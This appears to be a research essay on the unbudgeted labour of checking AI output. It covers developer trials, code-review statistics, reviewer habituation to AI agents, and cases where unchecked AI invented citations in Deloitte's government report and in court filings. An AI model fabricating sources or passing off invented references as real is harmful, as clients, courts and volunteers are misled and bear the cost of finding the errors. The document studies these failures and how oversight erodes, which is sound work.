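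The sponsors also sell remedies for the problems they measure. Hinds and colleagues recommend AI tools that draw on an organisation's own context, which Glean sells. Workday recommends investing in skills and redesigning jobs, and sells software that helps employers manage both. Their data may still be accurate, and university researchers took part in the BetterUp and Glean studies. But a company that sells a remedy benefits from a large estimate of the problem, and a broad definition of rework or botsitting makes the estimate larger. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards senior staff, technology companies and people who use AI.

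### What happened when researchers recorded the time

The best evidence that people misjudge these hours comes from software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether a developer could use AI on each task.

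Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The tools came from the first half of 2025, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement still matters for every survey above, because these developers had just done the work and were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

The developers recorded their own hours for each task. Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, which shows that checking can be separated from other work, though doing so takes many hours of watching video. The self-reported hours include the time developers spent on changes after a colleague reviewed their code, but not the colleague's time. If AI made the code slower to review, the 19% figure doesn't include that extra time.

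Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average, and 34% without correcting for a chance imbalance between the two sets of tasks. The choice of average can even reverse a result. If AI makes nine one-hour tasks 10% slower and one 20-hour task 20% faster, tasks take 7% longer on average, but total hours fall by 11%. A manager planning staff time needs the total, which Lijo recommends reporting. The trial also cannot show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task with and without AI. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

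METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits (METR, 2026). The ranges around these estimates are wide, from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for new recruits.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers who used AI agents could not easily say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Time spent checking will be hard to measure for the same reason, since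 a person may glance at three agents while answering email.

Computer activity logs don't rely on workers' memories. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis of 443 million hours of activity at more than 1,100 organisations by ActivTrak, which sells work-monitoring software. It attributes a doubling of time spent on email and messaging, and a 9% fall in focused work, to AI. Some of the extra messages may be questions about AI drafts, but such logs don't show which ones. It is also unclear whether AI caused the changes, because busy organisations may adopt it fastest.

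### Time saved by not checking

Even perfect records of time would be misleading without records of errors. The title of Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes, leaving the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with. A time study would record 84 minutes saved for the careless analyst and 56 for the careful one.

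Lijo therefore proposes measuring time and errors together. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the working time with and without AI, and let $D_A$ and $D_B$ equal 1 if the finished work contains a fault. An independent auditor looks for faults in both sets of work without knowing which is which. The two measures are

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{E[T_A]}{E[T_B]}, \qquad \delta = \Pr(D_A = 1) - \Pr(D_B = 1).$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of working time saved and $\delta$ is the increase in the residual error rate. If AI saves time but lets more faults through, it is worth using as long as each extra fault costs less than

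$$\lambda^* = \frac{\tau\,E[T_B]}{\delta}.$$

For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task and adds three faulty outputs in every hundred, $\lambda^*$ is $18/0.03$, or 600 minutes. The firm saves time overall if an error takes less than ten hours to fix.

Lijo also models what happens when a worker trusts the AI too much. In the example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it wastes ten hours. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a worker who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is will finish each task about 12 minutes sooner. After counting the time lost to extra errors, she loses 33.5 minutes per task, but an employer that judges her by speed will see only the 12 minutes saved.

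### Do employers allow for checking?

The strongest evidence that an employer budgets for checking AI output would be a lowered output target, a reviewer hired to do the checking or a billing code for it. The surveys provide weaker evidence.

In Workday's survey, nearly nine in ten organisations said they had updated fewer than half of their roles to include AI-related skills. Even the updated roles may not include time for checking AI output, because a job description can mention AI skills without setting aside hours for it.

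Workday also reports how 1,700 business leaders use the gains from AI. The most common answer was more strategic work, at 53%, while 45% said they reduce employees' workload and 32% said they increase output without hiring. Checking is not among the seven uses in the results, although a lighter workload would leave time for it. Some of that time seems to go to additional work. Among the enthusiastic users whom Workday identifies as having the most rework, 56% use AI to take on more tasks.

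Many employers haven't decided how workers should use the time AI saves them. BCG (2026), a consulting firm, found that 42% of regular AI users in frontline jobs report saving at least a full working day a week, and that 66% get little or no guidance on how to use that time. BCG regards this as lost value for the organisation, but the unassigned time could also make checking possible, since workers can spend some of it reading drafts properly. They would lose that time once their managers raised their targets, unless the hours for checking were already budgeted.

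Hinds and colleagues include "unbudgeted" in their definition of botsitting, so the word isn't a finding about employers. Their results on layoffs are more informative. Where employers had cited AI as a reason for layoffs, workers spent 45% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 35% where there had been no layoffs. In the first group, 71% sometimes delivered work they couldn't explain, compared with 27% in the second. This is consistent with employers cutting staff because they expect AI to save time, then leaving the remaining people too busy to check its output. However, the survey covers only one point in time, and companies that blame AI for layoffs may simply use more of it. Heavy users reported more of both behaviours.

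Employers also influence checking by what they measure. In organisations that measured only productivity, 74% of workers admitted to at least one behaviour that Hinds and colleagues class as careless or irresponsible use of AI, compared with 64% in organisations that also measured quality. These figures are only a rough guide to skipped checks, because the category includes using software that the employer hasn't approved.

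In *How Much Time Do Your Employees Spend Botsitting?* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), Hinds and Leonardi urge leaders to account for the hidden labour of overseeing AI. Their advice suggests that most employers don't already do so, but we can't tell from it how many do.

### Why managers may plan for too little

Employers are unlikely to set aside hours that they don't think anyone needs. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reports that most ordinary workers disagree with their bosses that AI shortens the working day. This may be because senior people use AI differently. BambooHR found that vice-presidents and top executives spend nearly twice as much time with AI each day as employees who manage nobody. An executive who asks for a summary of a long document may need to check very little, and may assume that the analyst who wrote the document saved just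 as much time. Still, some managers in BetterUp's survey received workslop from their own staff.

Workers' estimates are not necessarily accurate. The developers in METR's first trial wrongly thought that AI had made them faster. Outside experts were wrong too. Economists predicted that AI would cut task time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Suppose a firm had used the machine-learning experts' forecast to plan a task that takes two hours without AI. It would have allowed 74 minutes, but with the slowdown METR recorded, the task would have taken 143. Not all of the extra 69 minutes would be checking, but the developer would have to make up the time, and checking is easier to cut than writing the code. Developers can therefore end up absorbing the checking or skipping it, even though no manager decided against paying for it.

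### Records that would settle the question

A law or consulting firm that bills by the hour could add a time code for checking AI output and compare the hours staff record with the hours in its project plans. The code would miss unpaid evening work, because people who fear looking slow may record only the hours the plan allows. Short anonymous diaries, filled in by staff on randomly chosen days, would help to reveal the unrecorded hours.

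Targets and staffing would be easier to study, since employers already keep those figures. A researcher could compare how many reports a firm expected from each analyst, and how many people it assigned to review them, before and after it adopted AI. If the expected output doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, the firm would have half as much review time available for each report, whatever its policy on human oversight. Software companies come closest to having such data, because their systems record who reviewed each change to the code.

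The firm would also need to audit a sample of finished work to learn how many errors its checks miss. Auditing unchecked AI drafts could show whether it is safe to stop checking, but judging by Lijo's figures, this would probably take a lot of time. To be 95% confident that an AI system's error rate is below 0.85%, a firm would have to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no faults. If each draft took 3 hours, as the warehouse report did, the audit would take 1,056 hours, or more than half a working year for one person.

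## What happens to code review when AI writes the code?

A programmer who wants to change shared code usually opens a pull request, which shows her colleagues the lines she proposes to add or delete. A colleague reads the change, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code.

Code review is the best-measured kind of checking because the software records every step. Researchers can see when a pull request opened, who reviewed it, what they wrote and when it was merged. Many companies also log incidents, the failures that disrupt a running service. But the records don't show how long or how carefully anyone read the code. If a pull request waits nine hours for a reviewer who then spends ten minutes on it, the log shows only a delay of just over nine hours. An approval looks the same whether the reviewer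 read every line or none, and a missed fault doesn't appear in the records until it causes a problem.

Besides catching faults, review passes on knowledge, trains newcomers and keeps a team aware of what is changing, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). A team that skips review therefore loses some of its knowledge of its own code. If an AI system wrote the change, possibly nobody understands it, whereas a human author would at least have understood her own work.

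### Longer waits and more incidents

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) is based on two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros AI sells analytics software to engineering managers. For each team, the report compares the two quarters in which developers used AI least with the two in which they used it most.

Median time in review was 442% higher in the high-use quarters, and the median wait before a review started was 157% longer. Merges without any review rose by 31%, and incidents per pull request rose by 243%.

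These comparisons cannot show that AI caused the changes. AI use has grown almost everywhere, so a team's high-use quarters will usually be its most recent ones. Anything else that happened over the same two years, such as layoffs or stricter incident reporting, would look like an effect of AI. The average pull request also became 51% longer, and Faros AI has not yet tested how much of the rise in incidents comes from that extra length alone.

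The incident figure is also hard to reconcile with two others in the same analysis, so the increase is more believable than its reported size. Monthly incidents rose by 58%, and each developer merged 16% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, not the reported 243%. The figures may come from different sets of teams, since Faros AI published any measure for which it had data from at least six companies. Or a few teams that started with hardly any incidents may have pulled the average up.

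The 31% also needs care because it appears to be a count of merges, and developers were merging more overall. If so, the share of merges without review rose by only about 13%, for example from 10.0% to 11.3%. However, Faros AI includes reviews by AI, which examined a quarter of pull requests in this dataset and none in the previous one. The share of merges reviewed by humans may therefore have fallen further than these figures show.

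Faros AI takes the longer review times as a sign that reviewers are working harder on code that wasn't ready. But those times also include time when nobody is reading the code. LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report '26* (2026) separates waiting from reviewing, using data from 8.1 million pull requests. LinearB sells tools for managing software teams, including an AI reviewer. Its figures are 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of pull requests took no longer than the times given. Pull requests that developers wrote with AI help waited 496 minutes for a reviewer, compared with 201 minutes for those written without it. Once review began, the AI-assisted ones took 194 minutes and the others 252, even though the AI-assisted ones were 2.6 times as large.

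So at least some of the extra time is spent waiting in a queue. LinearB suggests that reviewers may be scanning AI code for obvious problems without evaluating all of it. Its measure of review time runs until the merge, so it includes any hours the reviewer spent on something else as well as the time spent reading.

Teams merged 84% of manual pull requests within 30 days, but only 33% of those that AI agents had opened on their own. LinearB attributes part of the gap to ownership, since often nobody is trying to get an agent's pull request finished. Studies that look only at merged code leave out any time reviewers spent on pull requests that were abandoned.

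### Do reviewers get used to AI code?

A reviewer who has approved fifty sound pull requests from the same AI agent may read the fifty-first less closely, an effect called habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews.

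When each person's reviews are taken in order, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on the code fell 22% over the same span, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between those halves, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

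Reviewers varied a lot around the average, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% less so. Approval rates are low throughout because most of the early reviews contained only comments, with no approval or request for corrections. These comment-only reviews fell from 61% to 52% of the total, and requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

Yu and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserve more trust. They may have been struggling with a growing backlog, so that pull requests waited longer and then got approved. Or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect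 the code as closely as before.

This argument is weak, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to change. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line with constant attention would find fewer faults, so she would approve more and comment less, which is the pattern in the data. The agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

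The paper's other tests narrow the possible explanations but don't settle whether reviewers became habituated or the agents improved. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter. Both facts are consistent with either explanation. A third test counts against better agents, because the number of AI pull requests a person had already reviewed predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas an improved agent reaches all reviewers at about the same time. But each person's review count rises with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically.

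A follow-up by some of the same researchers complicates the earlier findings. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the wording of 10,104 comments by these reviewers. If people were reviewing less carefully, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. Reviewers did write fewer comments, but four measures of the wording, including variety of vocabulary and technical detail, showed no decline with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 18 words. This doesn't rule out habituation, since a reviewer who stops reading leaves no comment to analyse.

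Huang and colleagues showed with a model that a reviewer can behave like this without being biased, but the cause still matters when choosing a remedy. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and adding a second review after a long run of approvals. Both could interrupt a habit, but neither gives an overloaded team more time, and the second reviews would take up some of the time it has.

### Does the developer count as a reviewer?

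Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. They collected the full pull-request history of 2,860 public projects, up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of their AI agents' pull requests with no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to roughly the same level as the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

This finding and the habituation result can both be true, though Agarwal and colleagues present them as conflicting. Yu and colleagues studied only reviews that took place, so their data excludes pull requests that nobody reviewed. Projects may have started reviewing more of their AI code while individual reviewers gave each change less attention. The two studies also overlap for only a few months of heavy AI use.

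A review can mean very different things, however. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part:

| Humans who reviewed the merged change | AI agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer responsible for it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

*Averages across projects. The top row is higher than the rates for early 2026 because it gives small projects as much weight as large ones and covers the whole period.*

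The developer responsible for an AI agent's pull request is the one who set the agent to work. The table can be read in two ways, depending on whether she counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is the author, she does, and 65.5% of the agents' changes received independent review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. On that reading, AI has made independent review more common. If the agent is a tool, like a text editor, she is reviewing her own work, and only 25.4% of the agents' changes received independent review, about half the human rate.

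Treating the agent as a tool is the better guide to oversight. When a colleague reviews a human-written change, two people have worked through the code, but at most one has when only the developer reads what her agent wrote. She also gave the agent its instructions, so if she misunderstood the task, she is likely to miss the same misunderstanding in the code. Her reading can still catch the agent's slips. But the firm has saved a colleague's time by going without a second reader, and if a study counts the developer as that reader, its results will leave out both the time saved and the added risk.

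The records also make it hard to tell how much the developer checked. A single comment from her counts as a review, but if she reads every line on her own computer before opening the pull request and then merges it without commenting, the record shows no review.

Projects also seem to choose which AI changes to check. Among those that merged some code unreviewed, 69% of the agents' changes to tests went through without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes varied much less, from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams sort the agents' work by how risky it seems. That would be a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but it is odd to review tests less, because a faulty test can let through faults in all the code it is supposed to check, including code that AI writes later.

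### The same coverage, with less scrutiny

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI developers should have to show auditors that they understand their own work. To support this proposal, the paper measures how often people review code and how much they comment on it in 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. A change counts as reviewed only if a person other than the author formally reviewed it, so a developer checking her own agent's code doesn't count.

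By this stricter measure, coverage held up well for most changes, at about 80% for those with no sign of AI use and about 70% for those with traces of it. The gap disappears when the average gives more weight to projects with more regular contributors. These rates are much higher than those in Agarwal's sample, probably because projects at well-known AI organisations are run more formally than the average public project.

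Human review of ordinary changes barely moved, but it fell for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merges grew from 5% to 15%. Across all groups, review coverage fell from about 76% to about 68%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so the accounts' code may or may not come from AI. Part of the fall in their review rate reflects new projects entering the data. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026.

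Comments fell much more than coverage. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI changes as they had written on ordinary changes in early 2024. For changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. Their totals make it possible to separate what reviewers did from how much code they received:

| Reviewed changes | Lines per change | Comments per change | Comments per 1,000 lines |
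|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

Reviewers still commented, but wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change. The rest of the fall in comments relative to the amount of code comes from changes getting longer, by 65% without detected AI and by 111% with it. The typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

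Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only when it left a trace, such as a signature in the record of a change, and some widely used tools leave none by default. Much of the code in the "no AI detected" row may therefore be AI-written too, so the similar decline in both groups doesn't show that AI is irrelevant.

These data come close to measuring coverage, but comments are only an indirect sign of the detection rate. If the longer changes contain as many faults per line as before, and comments reflect the faults that reviewers find, the detection rate has fallen by more than half while coverage has hardly changed. Both conditions are uncertain, because the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would read closely, and AI reviewers may now raise small points that people used to raise. Still, Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research that linked participation in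 code review to the number of defects after release, so a decline in participation is a reason to worry.

A company can truthfully report that people still review four-fifths of its changes, even if those people examine much less of the code. To measure how thorough the reviews are, it would have to trace later faults back to the reviews that missed them, or plant known faults and count how many its reviewers catch. Ordinary review records aren't enough, because they can show that a change had no reviewer but not whether a review was useful.

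### Amazon and the senior engineers

When AI code causes problems, an obvious response is to have more experienced people check it. Faros AI argues that this work already falls on senior engineers, because AI code tends to look competent and its faults are in the logic, where only a careful reader who knows the system well will find them. In March 2026, newspapers reported that Amazon was about to require such checks, but Amazon denies it.

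Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. A briefing note for the engineers' weekly meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica (*After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

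Amazon, however, says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread so widely, and says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. It adds that the Financial Times has corrected parts of its first report.

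The leaked documents fit this account poorly, though they don't disprove it. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI from the briefing note before the meeting. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset", first reported by Business Insider, under which engineers must get two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. Such a rule wouldn't contradict Amazon's denial, which concerns only requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

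If Amazon did introduce the sign-off, the change moved the work of checking from the engineers who use AI to their senior colleagues. That would count as budgeted checking only if the company also took other work off the senior engineers or hired more of them. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, but the first 14,000 were mostly middle managers, so the cuts alone don't show that the company was short of reviewers.

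By Amazon's account, the faulty AI output was advice, which does not go through code review. A colleague reviewing the engineer's next step might have questioned it, but the advice needed checking earlier, when the engineer read it and decided whether to look up how old the wiki page was.

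## Who pays when unchecked AI work leaves the organisation?

Amazon can respond to an incident by changing how its own engineers work, but a client, court or volunteer who receives unchecked AI output from another organisation cannot change how that organisation works. These recipients often find the faults themselves. Some get money back, but the amount depends mainly on their power over the sender and very little on how long they spent checking.

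### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cited some books and articles that do not exist.

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code. According to a letter from Deloitte that the Department of Finance later released, the team also used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. An AI system can change or invent a source while formatting a citation, so someone has to look up every reference again, whereas a person's formatting usually needs only a quick look for misplaced commas.

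Deloitte's own staff were responsible for that check, and the firm had trained them to review all AI output against source materials. On 2 September 2025 it told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed this output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the first describes staff doing the check but catching too few errors, while the second suggests that they skipped at least part of it. Deloitte does not state in either letter how much time the team had for checking.

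Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found the faults. According to Accounting Times, he noticed more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues. A journalist at the Australian Financial Review then sent DEWR a list of doubtful references, including two books credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither exists. Deloitte had also cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify design principles for the software. The journalist pointed out that the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

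Rudge knew the field well enough to find the references suspicious, and Crawford knew at once that she had not written the books. DEWR, which had already accepted and paid for the report, would have had to search for the references.

The discovery made more work for DEWR. DEWR demanded an explanation from Deloitte the same afternoon, received more questions about faulty case citations five days later, and spent weeks pressing for a corrected report. It also complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had assured the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause. The cause affects how much a client needs to recheck. If footnotes contain typing mistakes, the client only needs to have them corrected, but if AI invented them, the client also has to find out what else AI wrote. Here, the report's summary of the court case was also wrong.

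Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, 97,587.11 Australian dollars, at DEWR's request. That was about 22% of the contract price, according to figures in the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. DEWR argued that the last instalment had depended on a report of professional quality. The payment schedule therefore determined the size of the refund, and nobody tried to work out how many hours people had lost to the errors. If the last instalment had been 5% of the fee, DEWR would have recovered much less with the same argument. The published letters contain no mention of a payment to Rudge or Crawford.

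Deloitte says the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but a replacement reference has to exist and also support the claim it is cited for.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in October, of which 587 involved lawyers. A separate British list reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases the same month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

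The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in the fourth with more than five weeks left. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered.

Better models probably explain much of the fall, but the remaining faults may be harder to find, since a real case that doesn't support the argument takes longer to detect than an invented one. Output from specialist research software also still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal AI tools produced false material in 17% to 33% of answers, though the products have changed since.

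A case enters the database only after someone has noticed a fault and a judge has written about it. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track fake citations beyond these cases. The total of 2,334 could mean that courts catch 90% of about 2,600 faulty filings, or 10% of about 23,000, so the database cannot provide the residual error rate. Deloitte's errors present the same problem, because nobody knows how many other consulting reports that no specialist has read contain invented references.

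Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's work, but they can still miss fabricated material. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, one side filed briefs full of quotations and citations invented by AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the other side's lawyers appeared unaware of them until the court demanded an explanation.

### How two large law firms missed the errors

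*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, shows how several lawyers can each assume that someone else has checked the work. In April 2025, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates filed a ten-page brief for the plaintiff. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. A lawyer at Ellis George had used AI to write an outline, and K&L Gates based the brief on it without knowing where the citations came from.

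The lawyers later gave sworn statements to the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025). The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief had verified the cases he had found himself, but he believed that Ellis George had already checked the ones in the outline. A K&L Gates partner assumed that someone would check every citation before filing. The lawyer who had used AI did not check the citations or ask anyone else to.

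K&L Gates had a policy that blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they had completed training. But that policy could not stop AI text from arriving by email from a trusted colleague at another firm. The two firms told the court that the AI use was an attempt to save time during "a period of constrained resources". Lawyers also have the least time to check work in such periods.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge, found the fakes while serving as the court's special master, an outside official appointed to help with part of a case. He found the brief persuasive enough to look up the authorities it cited, and when he could not confirm two of them, he emailed the lawyers. They removed those two and sent the brief back with about half a dozen AI errors still in it, in effect treating his partial check as a complete one. They disclosed the AI use only after he formally ordered them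 to explain themselves. Wilner wrote that he had almost put the invented material into a judicial order.

Wilner's fees for dealing with the matter came to about 26,100 dollars. State Farm had paid them in advance, and he ordered the plaintiff's law firms to repay the full amount. State Farm's own lawyers put their costs at nearly 25,000 dollars, but he awarded only 5,000 because he did not think full compensation was necessary to deter others. That left almost 20,000 dollars unreimbursed, though not all of it was due to the fakes, since the lawyers' figure included writing State Farm's own brief on the same issue. Wilner also threw out the plaintiff's briefs and denied her the documents she was seeking, although he wrote that she was clearly not at fault.

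If checking a citation takes ten minutes (an invented figure), the lawyers could have checked all 27 in four and a half hours. That would have cost as much as the special master's fees alone only if the lawyers charged 5,800 dollars an hour.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, had much more explicit rules. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) describes two compulsory training modules and an office manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". In April 2026 the firm nevertheless apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI errors in its filings in the Prince Global Holdings case. It listed roughly 40 corrections, some of which fixed ordinary human mistakes.

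The firm admitted that its lawyers had not followed the AI policy. Its general procedure for reviewing citations had also failed to catch the errors. The main filing was an emergency motion, so the lawyers may well have been short of time, and an instruction to verify everything doesn't give them more time.

Carrier Management (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. A Sullivan & Cromwell partner phoned its lawyers to thank them and apologise. Neither account of his letter mentions any payment, so Boies Schiller or its client presumably paid for the time spent finding the errors. Above the Law reports that the mistakes delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks in their attempt to recover money for fraud victims.

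### Who gets repaid

Other recipients have done better. Gordon Rees, another large firm, voluntarily paid more than 55,000 dollars in legal fees after citing invented cases in a court filing, according to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. The judge reprimanded the lawyer responsible but did not sanction the firm.

Even a court order may not bring prompt payment. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. The National Law Review reports that the judge in what is probably the same case entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who therefore lost without a trial.

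In *Noland*, the court fined the lawyer 10,000 dollars but awarded nothing to the other side, partly because its lawyers had not spotted the fakes. This has some logic, since they had spent no time exposing them. The court had found the fakes itself, and nobody bills for a salaried judge's time. The 26,100 dollars in *Lacey* is unusual because the special master billed for work that judges normally do as part of their salaried job. When a judge spends days on invented citations, taxpayers pay for that time and other people wait longer for their cases to be heard.

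Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median was 3,000 dollars, counting both fines and fee awards. If the four and a half hours of checking in *Lacey* had cost the firms 600 dollars an hour, the total would have been 2,700 dollars. Spending that much would save money only if an unchecked brief had more than a 90% chance of drawing the median penalty. For the 31,100 dollars that the firms in *Lacey* had to pay, a 9% chance would be enough. The usual penalty is therefore too small to give firms a financial reason to check on its own, though lost cases and damaged reputations give them further reasons.

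### Volunteers who maintain software

Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, whose code is public. The people who decide which changes to accept, called maintainers, are often volunteers. They can't fine a careless contributor or withhold a fee.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. They recruited through public software projects and LinkedIn, so the sample includes people who review code as part of a paid job. Of the respondents, 78% said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 26% and a minor one for another 35%.

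Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that such submissions leave to the reviewer. A pull request may pass its automatic tests and have a polished description, but leave out why the change is needed, what its author tested, or who will maintain the code. The reviewer has to find this out before she can judge the change. Even correct code can create this work, because she doesn't yet know that it is correct. She immediately has to do extra checks and ask repeated questions, while other contributors wait.

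One respondent considered it unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The one measurement that Rahman and colleagues cite suggests that the average difference is smaller than this impression. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But counting rounds doesn't measure time, since a round can take a minute or an afternoon, and the average includes careful submissions.

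Reviewers now ask for more before they start reading. Two-thirds of respondents want an AI-written pull request to pass its tests first, 57% want a clear description, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19% apply the same criteria regardless of who or what wrote the change.

Passing the tests is often not enough. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept various changes that had passed, without asking for further explanation:

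| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

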